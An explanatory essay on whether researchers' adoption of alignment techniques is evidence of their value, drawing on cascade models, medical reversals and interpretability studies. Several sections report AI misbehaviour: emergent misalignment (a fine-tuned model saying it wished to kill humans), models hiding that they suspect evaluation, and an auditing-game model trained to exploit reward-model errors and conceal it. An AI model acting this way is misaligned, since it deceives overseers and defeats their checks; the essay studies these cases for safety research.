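# Adoption by other researchers as evidence of value in alignment research

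## What counts as adoption, and what is it meant to show?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. It mostly produces techniques for training models, looking inside them, or catching them misbehaving. Nobody can yet test whether such a technique would keep a far more capable system safe, so researchers look for other signs of its value. One common sign is adoption, which means that people who did not invent the technique cite it, reuse its code, build it into their tools, or deploy it in a product.

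When someone says that "people use" a technique, they can mean that researchers study it or that a company runs it in a product, and the two support different conclusions. Two techniques from interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to explain what happens inside a model, show the difference. The sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into parts that a person can hope to label, has a large research literature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of it in language processing. Probes, which are small classifiers that each look for one property in the same internal state, are used in a product with a mass audience. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google put into public versions of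 its Gemini models to detect attempts at misuse.

### The techniques in question

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations carry rich information about what the model is computing, but that people cannot interpret the raw numbers. Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors are ways of reading or changing activations.

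A linear probe is the simplest kind of probe. To build one that detects harmful intent, a researcher collects harmful and harmless requests, runs them all through the model and records the activations at one layer, often near the middle. Training then finds a weight for each activation. To score a new request, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and averages the totals over all the tokens. A score above a chosen threshold flags the request. This takes very little extra compute, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues point out that using a second language model to read every conversation instead could double the cost of the service. Some of their probes are more elaborate than a linear probe and pick out the highest-scoring tokens, so that a long harmless prompt cannot hide one harmful passage.

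Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions, each a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers. Training rewards it for rebuilding the original activations closely while using few directions at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* motivates the method with the observation that a single neuron (one of the model's basic computing units) often appears to respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is that the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron. If so, recovering the directions should recover the features. Researchers then look at the texts on which a direction becomes active and give it a label,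 such as "flattery", which is a guess that needs testing.

A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to a model's activations, or subtracts from them, while the model runs. It changes the model's behaviour, whereas a probe only reads the model's state. A common way to make one is to average the activations on texts that have some property and subtract the average on texts that lack it. Researchers have used steering to make a model answer in a chosen language. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* opens with a case closer to alignment, in which a team at Anthropic steered the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness that it was being tested.

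Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself during training. People compare or rate the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. They usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started, because without one it tends to produce strange answers that score well but aren't useful.

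### What adoption costs the adopter

It helps to sort the forms of adoption by how much the adopter would lose if the technique turned out to be worthless. A researcher who mentions it in one line would lose almost nothing, while a company that builds it into a product would lose more.

A background citation places a paper in its field and commits the citing researcher to very little, less than any other form of adoption. It is also the most common form. In *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (2019), Cohan, Ammar and colleagues had annotators sort about 11,000 citations from papers in computer science and medicine. The annotators labelled 58% as background, 29% as use of a method or dataset, and 13% as comparison of results. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) adds a judgement of whether the cited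 work was essential to the citing paper or only helped to position it. In a sample of 52 papers from computational linguistics, 0% of the 1,021 background citations were judged essential, compared with 98% of the 365 citations that recorded use. Neither sample comes from alignment research, where the shares may differ.

A plain citation count mixes all of these together. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists citation counts beside its participants' papers. One paper, on how training a model to write insecure code can lead to much broader misbehaviour, has 113 citations. The count shows that people noticed the paper, but somebody would have to read the citing papers to find out how many of those people used anything in it.

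When researchers cite a paper for its method, they have used the technique. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, cite several early papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* because they needed the tool. They wanted to know what changes inside a model when further training on a narrow task makes it misbehave, so they compared the SAE directions active before and after. If the method had given them nothing to work with, they would have lost the time they put into it.

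This kind of citation often comes with reuse of code, and how much work that takes depends a good deal on what the inventors release. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their method for translating activations into English, they also released the training code and trained translators for popular open models. A newcomer can start from those and skip the expensive training, but also inherits any mistakes in the code.

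Including a technique in a shared tool shifts the work of implementing it from users to the tool's maintainers. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes on a model while it generates text and can stop a response before the next token appears. Its developers had to write the library, make it work with two widely used systems for running models, and decide what should happen when a probe takes too long. Later users can try a probe with much less work. A technique can therefore gain many users soon after it enters a popular tool, and their number partly reflects the tool's convenience.

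Using a method in production raises problems that a research project can ignore. Khatri notes that existing software for reading activations serves offline research and does not run inside the systems that handle live traffic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists three obstacles that have kept probes from wide adoption. Accuracy is hard to reach, because a request to find a weakness in a program looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. The probe also has to raise the alarm as the model begins to give harmful help, while there is still time to intervene. And checking every token is practical only if engineers build the probe into the serving system. Each false alarm also interrupts a customer with a legitimate request.

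In an independent replication, a different team repeats a result with its own code, data or models. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from reproducibility, which is the easier task of rerunning the original code on the original data. Replication in their sense usually means rewriting the method from its published description. They describe this as labour-intensive and little studied in machine learning, though one researcher attempted it for 255 papers. For example, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire took Anthropic's published method for mapping the internal steps between a model's input and its output, and applied it to a case where the mechanism was already known.

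The order is rough, since running probes across a service like Gemini surely costs more money than repeating one study. Replication still belongs at the far end because the replicating team does the work from the beginning and gets no product from it, only an answer about whether the result holds.

### Effect, explanation and importance

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay about automating research, argues that adoption is the final test of a new machine learning technique, which succeeds only if others are still using it or building on it years later. Other measures, it argues, are easy to game. A developer can let test questions leak into the training data, or pick the one benchmark on which a method does well, and the weakness may show only when other people try to use the method.

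People cite adoption as evidence for at least three kinds of claim. An effect claim is that a technique does what its inventors report, for example that a probe catches harmful requests or a steering vector changes a model's behaviour. An explanation claim is that the stated reason the technique works is correct, or that its interpretation of the model is correct. An importance claim is that the technique helps with the problem alignment research exists to solve.

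A technique can have its intended effect even if the explanation for why it works is wrong. Suppose a team finds a direction in a model's activations that seems to encode whether a request is harmful. The team gives the model a harmful request, replaces the value along that direction with the value from a harmless one, and the model complies where it would have refused. This result does not establish that the model normally uses the direction to decide whether to refuse. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from earlier work. A direction can combine one part that tracks the concept but has no connection to the output with another that can change the output but is normally dormant. The edit carries a signal from the first part into the second and changes the answer by a route that the model does not use when left alone. Anyone who only wants to control the output can still use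 the direction, so its growing popularity would be little evidence that the explanation is true.

The same survey separates claims about how useful an SAE is from claims about what its directions mean and whether the model uses them in its computation, and it recommends different tests for each. Importance is a separate question, since a probe could catch every harmful request from today's users and still not help control a system that conceals its aims. Influence doesn't establish importance either. *AI Control* is a paper on how to get useful work out of models that might be trying to subvert their overseers. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* considers it clearly influential because it started a new subfield, but leaves open whether it will lower the probability of a catastrophe.

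### Why the field relies on indirect evidence

In many branches of engineering, claims that a piece of work is important are eventually tested in practice, as when a bridge has to carry traffic. Alignment researchers get some feedback of this kind. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. They cite recent incidents, including one in the institute's own testing. The failures that the field most wants to prevent are harder to observe.

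Some failures would be rare. If a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of a million, a test of ten thousand conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it. Others may be hidden. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects the problem to grow, because more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The failures that matter most may occur in systems that do not exist yet, and nobody could safely try out a technique on those systems anyway.

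How much this separates alignment from other sciences is debatable. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that only the last step, from "useful under these assumptions" to "helps us build superhuman AI safely", is unusually hard to verify, and that everything before it is about as hard to judge as in other fields. That seems right in principle. If so, adoption stands in for a test that somebody could run this month when it is used to support an effect claim, but nobody can run the test for an importance claim, so adopters are guessing along with everyone else. In practice, even the tests that people could run are often missing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many techniques for monitoring AI systems as new, with limits that researchers poorly understand.

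The main alternatives to adoption as indirect evidence of value are benchmark wins and theoretical arguments. A technique wins on a benchmark when it scores better than competing methods on a fixed set of test tasks, which researchers choose hoping that success on them indicates progress on the real goal. In a theoretical argument, researchers start from assumptions about how models or their training work and conclude that a technique should succeed or must fail, including on systems that nobody has built.

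## How much should a large number of adopters count?

If ten research groups adopt a technique, it is tempting to count ten votes in its favour. What the votes are worth depends on how each group made its choice. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, lets a reader put rough numbers on this. In its odds form the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

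The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The prior odds are the odds a reader gives the claim before learning of the adoption, and the posterior odds are the odds the reader should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this much adoption if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

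Suppose that half of all techniques that work catch on, along with a tenth of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 5, and a reader who gave a technique a 20% chance of working should raise that to 56% on learning that it caught on. Now suppose that, with good free software, 90% of the techniques that work catch on, along with 80% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.1, and the reader should raise the estimate only to 22%. The hard part in practice is estimating how often a worthless technique would have become just as popular.

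### When adopters copy one another

A worthless technique can become popular if each adopter relies on the ones before. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled this with a line of people who decide in turn whether to adopt something that is initially as likely to be worth adopting as not. Each person gets a private signal, such as the result of a quick trial, that is right with probability p. Each person also sees everyone's earlier choices but not their signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

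If p = 0.7 and the technique works, the first person follows their own signal and adopts with probability 0.7. If the first person adopts, the second can infer that the first had a favourable signal. The second person then adopts if their own signal is also favourable, and flips a coin if it is unfavourable, because the two signals cancel. The probability that both adopt is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595.

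The third person, seeing two adoptions, should also adopt, regardless of their own signal. An unfavourable signal would cancel the first adoption, but the second is still weak evidence in favour, because the second person is more likely to have had a favourable signal than to have flipped a coin. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted either way, so they learn nothing from that choice and are in the same position as the third, as is everyone after them. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

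The crowd can also go wrong. The first two people both reject the working technique with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195, and then everyone else rejects it too. In the remaining 21% of cases the first two disagree, their choices cancel, and the third person starts afresh. The probability that the crowd eventually settles on the right choice is therefore 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. For any p, it is

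p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

By symmetry, a technique that doesn't work still catches on about 25% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of the crowd's adoption is 0.753/0.247, or about 3.05. The first adopter contributes a factor of 2.33 (0.7/0.3) and the second contributes 1.31. Each later adopter contributes a factor of exactly 1, so two thousand adopters are no stronger evidence than two. If ten people instead tried the technique without seeing one another's choices, and all ten got favourable signals, the likelihood ratio would be 2.33 to the tenth power, or about 4,800.

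The table applies these ratios to an outside reader who starts at 20%, more sceptical than the people in the model, who start at 50%. It also gives results for p = 0.55, where each signal is only slightly better than a coin flip.

| Evidence in favour | Likelihood ratio (p = 0.7) | Reader's new belief | Likelihood ratio (p = 0.55) | Reader's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One private signal | 2.33 | 37% | 1.22 | 23% |
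| A cascade of any size | 3.05 | 43% | 1.31 | 25% |
| Three independent signals | 12.7 | 76% | 1.83 | 31% |
| Ten independent signals | about 4,800 | 99.9% | 7.4 | 65% |

With p = 0.7, three people who test a technique separately are better evidence than an unlimited number who follow each other. The lower value of p is probably more accurate for claims about importance, because trying out a technique for a week reveals little about them. Even ten separate opinions on such a claim would leave a sceptical reader far from certain.

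Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, arrived at the same idea independently. In one example, 100 people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private tip, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person with the one tip for A happens to choose first. The second person's tip cancels the first person's, leaving A's slight initial advantage, so the second person also chooses A. The third person learns nothing from the second person's choice and reasons in the same way. All 100 end up in A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. Nobody reasons badly, but the group loses out because the second person, by joining the first, withholds a tip that would have helped everybody else. Banerjee mentions academics who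 choose a "hot" topic as another case of people following others.

### What makes a crowd more informative

Both models depend on people seeing others' choices but not the reasons for them. If everyone could also see the earlier signals, the unfavourable ones would accumulate and a mistaken crowd would eventually correct itself. Alignment research falls between these two cases. A paper that compares a technique with a simpler baseline makes its signal public, whereas a background citation shows only that somebody chose to mention the technique.

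Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that with p = 0.75 and no public information, a crowd of 1,000 ends up in the right cascade 81% of the time. That rises to 86% if an average of one extra signal becomes public along the way, and to 98% with ten. A single public report can break a cascade even if it is less reliable than one person's private signal, because even a large crowd is following the signals of its first few members. The researchers give a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where hybrid seed corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers decided that it tasted worse, although it still yielded more.

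It also matters who chooses first. If the best-informed person does, everyone else should copy them, and the whole crowd's adoption gives no more evidence than that person's signal. Later members of the line would be better off if the first person were slightly less well informed than they are, because the second person would then use their own signal. The same problem arises in a field where everyone waits to see what one leading laboratory does. A well-informed person is more useful later in the line, because they have reason to trust their own evidence over the crowd's and can break a mistaken cascade.

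Unreported failures can mislead even when nobody copies anyone else. With p = 0.7, 30% of the people who try a worthless technique will get a favourable signal. If 33 people try it, we would expect about ten satisfied users. If the other 23 drop the technique and say nothing, an outsider sees ten independent adopters and no critics. The figure of 4,800 applies only if the ten adopters are the only people who tried the technique.

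### An experiment with parallel crowds

Nobody can rerun the history of a research field to see whether the same techniques would win again, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts did the equivalent for a small music market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where participants also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

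They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, so popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less so. It was also harder to predict which songs would win, since a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, in which the website listed the songs by popularity instead of scattering them at random. But the participants had also changed, from 36% female to 74%.

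Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Popularity was therefore some evidence of quality, mostly at the extremes. One likely reason results varied so widely is that people sampled so few songs. According to the *Supporting Online Material for Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability* (2006), the median participant listened to just one song, so download counts could determine which songs people heard at all. Researchers choosing among methods are in a similar position if they have time to try only one or two.

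A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 participants false download counts that reversed the true order of popularity. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. The comparison with research is limited because songs have no equivalent of a benchmark score or a failed replication that could correct the crowd. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger outside the laboratory, where marketing and critics add to it.

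In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how well-known scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that those who have will be given more. If credit also brings readers and collaborators, an early advantage can grow without any further evidence that the work is better.

### Other reasons for uptake

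In a cascade, people at least want to find out what works. Bikhchandani and colleagues list other causes of conformity that involve no judgement of quality. People may punish those who deviate, prefer to fit in, or gain from making the same choice as others. The last is common with software, since a widely used tool has more people who can answer questions about it. Unlike a cascade, conformity of this kind gets stronger as more people join, and a little bad news won't reverse it.

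Released code makes a technique easier to try, whether or not the technique is any good. The trained models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published with their method would have attracted some users even if the method were poor. Released code can also improve the evidence, because more people can run real tests, but only if they report what they find.

Prestige can attract adopters who haven't tested the method. Banerjee discusses a related model by Scharfstein and Stein, in which managers copy each other because they are rewarded for convincing someone else that they are right. A junior researcher who uses a famous laboratory's method may have a similar motive, since they will have less to explain if the project fails. Critics have said that prestige drove much of the interest in sparse autoencoders.

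Some methods also make it easy to produce papers. If a researcher can take an existing test, change the model or the training data and report the result, many follow-up papers will appear even when the original idea has little value. Conversely, a technique that spreads despite awkward code and an unknown inventor deserves more credit per user, because few worthless techniques would overcome those obstacles.

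### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, a finding from 2025, has had both kinds of uptake, easy follow-ups and laborious independent tests. It occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the examples and asked it questions unrelated to programming. When asked for its wish, one model answered that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it.

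The trained models gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a set of 48. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight after seeing the answers but had registered the 48 in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave such answers, and models trained on secure code did not become misaligned.

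An early outside attempt, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, trained GPT-4o on the same data with the same settings, so it was more a rerun than an independent replication. The model sounded chattier and more human, and the post proposes that the training had removed OpenAI's later adjustments rather than made the model malicious. A member of the original team replied that the test lacked the most important comparison, with models trained on secure code.

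Researchers at OpenAI changed much more. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated new insecure code and wrote bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any of these sets, but not after training on correct versions of them. A different model, o3-mini, also became misaligned when they used reinforcement learning to reward it for bad answers. They tested with 44 of the original questions and a stricter grader, and checked samples of the answers by hand. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London got misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports.

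Schreiber and Goldstein also replaced the questions. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete and had a model from another company, Claude Haiku 4.5, score the results. GPT-4o again became more misaligned, but training on insecure code had an effect in both of two training runs for only 2 of 12 open models. Bad medical advice had an effect in all 12, which is less surprising because some of the test sentences also concerned safety and harm. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested models with 822 prompts that people had written to real chatbots. They found the effect in open models from three developers, two of which Schreiber and Goldstein had not covered.

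These changes of question and grader matter because most other follow-ups use the same questions and the same grader. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that each new demonstration tends to train the model in a new way but keep the original style of test, in which a language model grades answers to a few questions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such a test would register misalignment whether or not it was there. Then all the studies that use it have at least a 5% chance of coming out positive together even if the claim is false. Unless a study uses a different test, the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20, however many studies there are, and a reader who starts at 20% confidence in the claim should not go above 83%.

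Two studies give some reason to worry about the shared test. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on two sets of harmless but odd preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. By the usual criteria, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers counted as misaligned, about the same share as another team had found after training on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that paper, then tested 8 open models with 13 training sets. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the original eight questions, but a broader test showed that they had become more discriminatory. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed under any of the training sets.

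Together, the replications strongly support the claim that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour in some models, but they also show that the original recipe is unreliable outside GPT-4o. Li and colleagues reduced the effect by an average of 52.5% by changing the format of the training data, for example from requests for advice to programming tasks, while keeping the content the same. Readers know about these limits because the teams published their weak and negative results, which adopters in a cascade cannot do.

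Some follow-up claims have held up less well. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original effect in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, and at first the model also recovered rapidly, after only 40 good examples. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they made the lengths similar.

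Researchers still disagree about what explains emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in GPT-4o's activations that seemed to represent "misaligned personas", and could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by steering along them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been well behaved. Li and colleagues argue against the explanation that models make a general switch to an evil persona. They extracted a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same model trained on bad medical advice. If both kinds of training worked through one shared direction, removing it should have made the second model behave better, but that model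 became more misaligned.

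## When does using a tool test whether it works?

People sometimes adopt a tool because others have, but they can also try it and keep it if it works. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that successful use of this kind is the best reason to believe in things nobody can see, such as electrons.

Hacking's example was a friend's search for free quarks, particles that would carry a third of an electron's charge. The experimenters suspended a small ball of superconducting niobium in a magnetic field and gradually changed its charge to find out whether the charge switched sign at zero or at a third of a unit. When Hacking asked how they changed the charge, his friend said they sprayed the ball with positrons to increase it or with electrons to decrease it. This convinced Hacking that anything people can spray must be real.

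Spraying relies on only one property of the electron, its charge. According to *Evidence for a New Entity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hacking worried that this was not enough. A more demanding version of the argument requires that people can build new devices that use well-understood properties of electrons to investigate something less certain. In the chapter *Experimentation and scientific realism*, Hacking describes entities used this way as "instruments not for thinking but for doing". The book's main example is a gun at Stanford that fired electrons with their spins aligned, which physicists used to test whether a weak nuclear interaction treats left and right alike. If they had been badly wrong about how electrons behave, the gun would not have worked, and they would have known.

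Hacking did not think that using electrons proves any particular theory of them. Physicists can agree on how an electron responds to a magnet and still disagree about what an electron is. Applied to alignment techniques, his argument supports claims about what a technique does much better than claims about why it works. The argument also depends on users having a good chance of noticing when the tool fails, which physicists in a laboratory usually have and alignment researchers often lack.

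### Visible and silent failure

A tool fails visibly if the user can tell from the result that something went wrong, and silently if the result looks the same as success. If a steering vector should make a model answer in French and the answer comes out in English, anyone can see the problem. But if a tool for finding hidden motives reports that a model has none, the user can't tell from the report whether the model has no hidden motives or the tool failed to find them. Many tools can fail in both ways. When a chatbot's misuse monitor flags an innocent request, the customer may complain, but nobody hears about an attack it misses.

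A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a tool that works never disappoints its user, while each use of a worthless tool has a probability v of exposing it, after which the user drops it. If the uses are independent, a worthless tool survives n of them with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio from learning that someone still uses the tool is therefore

1 / (1 − v)ⁿ

If a reader starts out 20% confident in the tool and v = 10%, thirty uses give a ratio of about 24 and should raise that confidence to about 86%. If v is only 0.1%, thirty uses give a ratio of 1.03, which should barely change the reader's confidence. Even a thousand uses would raise it only to about 40%.

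*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives an example of silent failure in interpretability. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. The researchers trained models to use a secret word internally, such as "leaf" or "moon", without disclosing it, and then trained oracles on those models' activations. The oracles developed blind spots for specific concepts. Someone relying on such an oracle could get a fluent answer with no hint that the oracle had learned to ignore the concept in question. The researchers could detect the blind spots because they had chosen the secret words themselves.

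### Medical reversals

Doctors give the same treatments to many patients and have strong reasons to care whether they work. If use alone could weed out worthless tools, it should do so in medicine.

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, looked for medical reversals, meaning established practices that a randomised trial had found to be no better than an older or lesser treatment. They searched *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices. They identified 415 apparent reversals and dropped 19 that systematic reviews contradicted, leaving 396. That was 13% of all the trials and 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices. The other 1,373 trials tested new practices, so they could not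 have found reversals.

The share of all medical practices that are useless may be lower than a quarter, because researchers are more likely to run a trial when they already doubt a practice, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals, while the others had an inconclusive review or none. *The frequency of medical reversals*, a similar study of cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, a lower rate of 13%. Still, hundreds of practices had become established without users noticing that they did not help.

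For example, national guidelines recommended compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings developed a clot, compared with 10.5% of those who did not. A doctor who prescribed the stockings would have seen nine in ten patients avoid a clot, but could not have seen that about as many would have avoided one without them. The stockings also caused harm, with adverse events in 5% of the patients who wore them and 1% of the others.

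People can even see improvement when they would have improved more without the tool. In another trial, people on a weight-loss programme who used a wearable activity tracker lost an average of 3.5 kg over two years, and many were probably pleased with it. But those who recorded their progress on a website instead lost 5.9 kg.

A doctor has much more at stake in a treatment than a researcher has in a citation. High stakes give people a reason to find out whether something works, but they still need to compare results with and without it.

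### Batch normalisation

Engineers can test whether batch normalisation helps by training the same neural network with and without it. The method adds a step between the network's layers. For each small batch of training examples, this step rescales every activation to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and then usually applies a scale and shift that the network learns. By 2018, the method had more than 6,000 citations and most deep learning models used it by default.

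Ioffe and Szegedy, who invented batch normalisation, suggested in 2015 that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift". As a network trains, its earlier layers change, so the distribution of each later layer's inputs keeps shifting and the layer has to readjust. Normalisation should make the inputs more stable, so that later layers have less readjusting to do. This became the most widely accepted explanation.

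In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation by making the inputs unstable again. They trained an image classifier with random noise added after the normalisation step, and changed the noise's mean and variance at every training step. If batch normalisation helped by stabilising inputs, the noise should have removed the benefit. Instead, the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than one without it, although its inputs were less stable than those of either. The same amount of noise stopped the network without batch normalisation from training at all.

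They then tried a broader definition of covariate shift. For each layer, they calculated the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the layer's weights, before and after the earlier layers were updated. A large difference would mean that the layer had been adjusting to inputs that had since changed. Networks with batch normalisation often showed a larger difference than those without, yet still trained better.

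Santurkar and colleagues propose that batch normalisation helps by making the error change more smoothly as the weights change. The gradient then stays reliable over a longer distance, so training can safely take larger steps. Other ways of normalising had similar benefits, even when they made the inputs less stable than they were without normalisation. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) instead attributes the benefit to training the length and direction of the weights separately.

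The engineers were right that batch normalization worked, but their use of it was no evidence about why. They would have used it just as much whether it worked by reducing covariate shift, by making the error smoother, or in some way nobody had thought of, so the likelihood ratio of their adoption between these explanations is about 1.

### Users who do not notice

This is a particular problem for interpretability tools because they produce explanations. The engineer can look at a training curve, but someone reading an explanation of a model often has nothing to compare it with.

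Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied whether such tools help data scientists notice problems. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what commonly goes wrong in their work, such as missing values being filled in badly. They then built six common problems into a task for 11 participants. Each participant received US census data from 1994, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two popular tools. The tools were SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction, and a version of generalised additive models, which are simple enough to plot one input at a time.

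For one problem, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average for the whole dataset, so the model's predictions spiked at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One saw the spike, could not say why it was there, and decided that it "makes sense" because the explanation showed it clearly. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet the participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

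People trusted the tools partly because they were popular. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted to not fully understanding SHAP's values but noted that the tool was pretty popular. Both would count as users in a survey of adoption, but like the later members of an information cascade, they would add no information about whether the tools work.

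Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists with the same data and tools. They showed about half of the participants false charts, with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw the false charts had less confidence in the model, so they were not accepting everything they saw. But both groups had about the same confidence in the explanations and considered the model about equally ready for deployment. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated it favourably for deployment. For each type of chart, at most 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores meant.

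People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Regular users might also do better than participants who worked with an unfamiliar dataset in a single session. But practice helps only if people sometimes find out they were wrong.

### Auditing games

Researchers can expose silent failures by planting a flaw, so that somebody knows the right answer. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and people who do not know the objective try to find it.

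Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to score well by exploiting errors in reward models, the models that predict people's ratings during RLHF. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of the same model, describe the training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

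Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find the objective.

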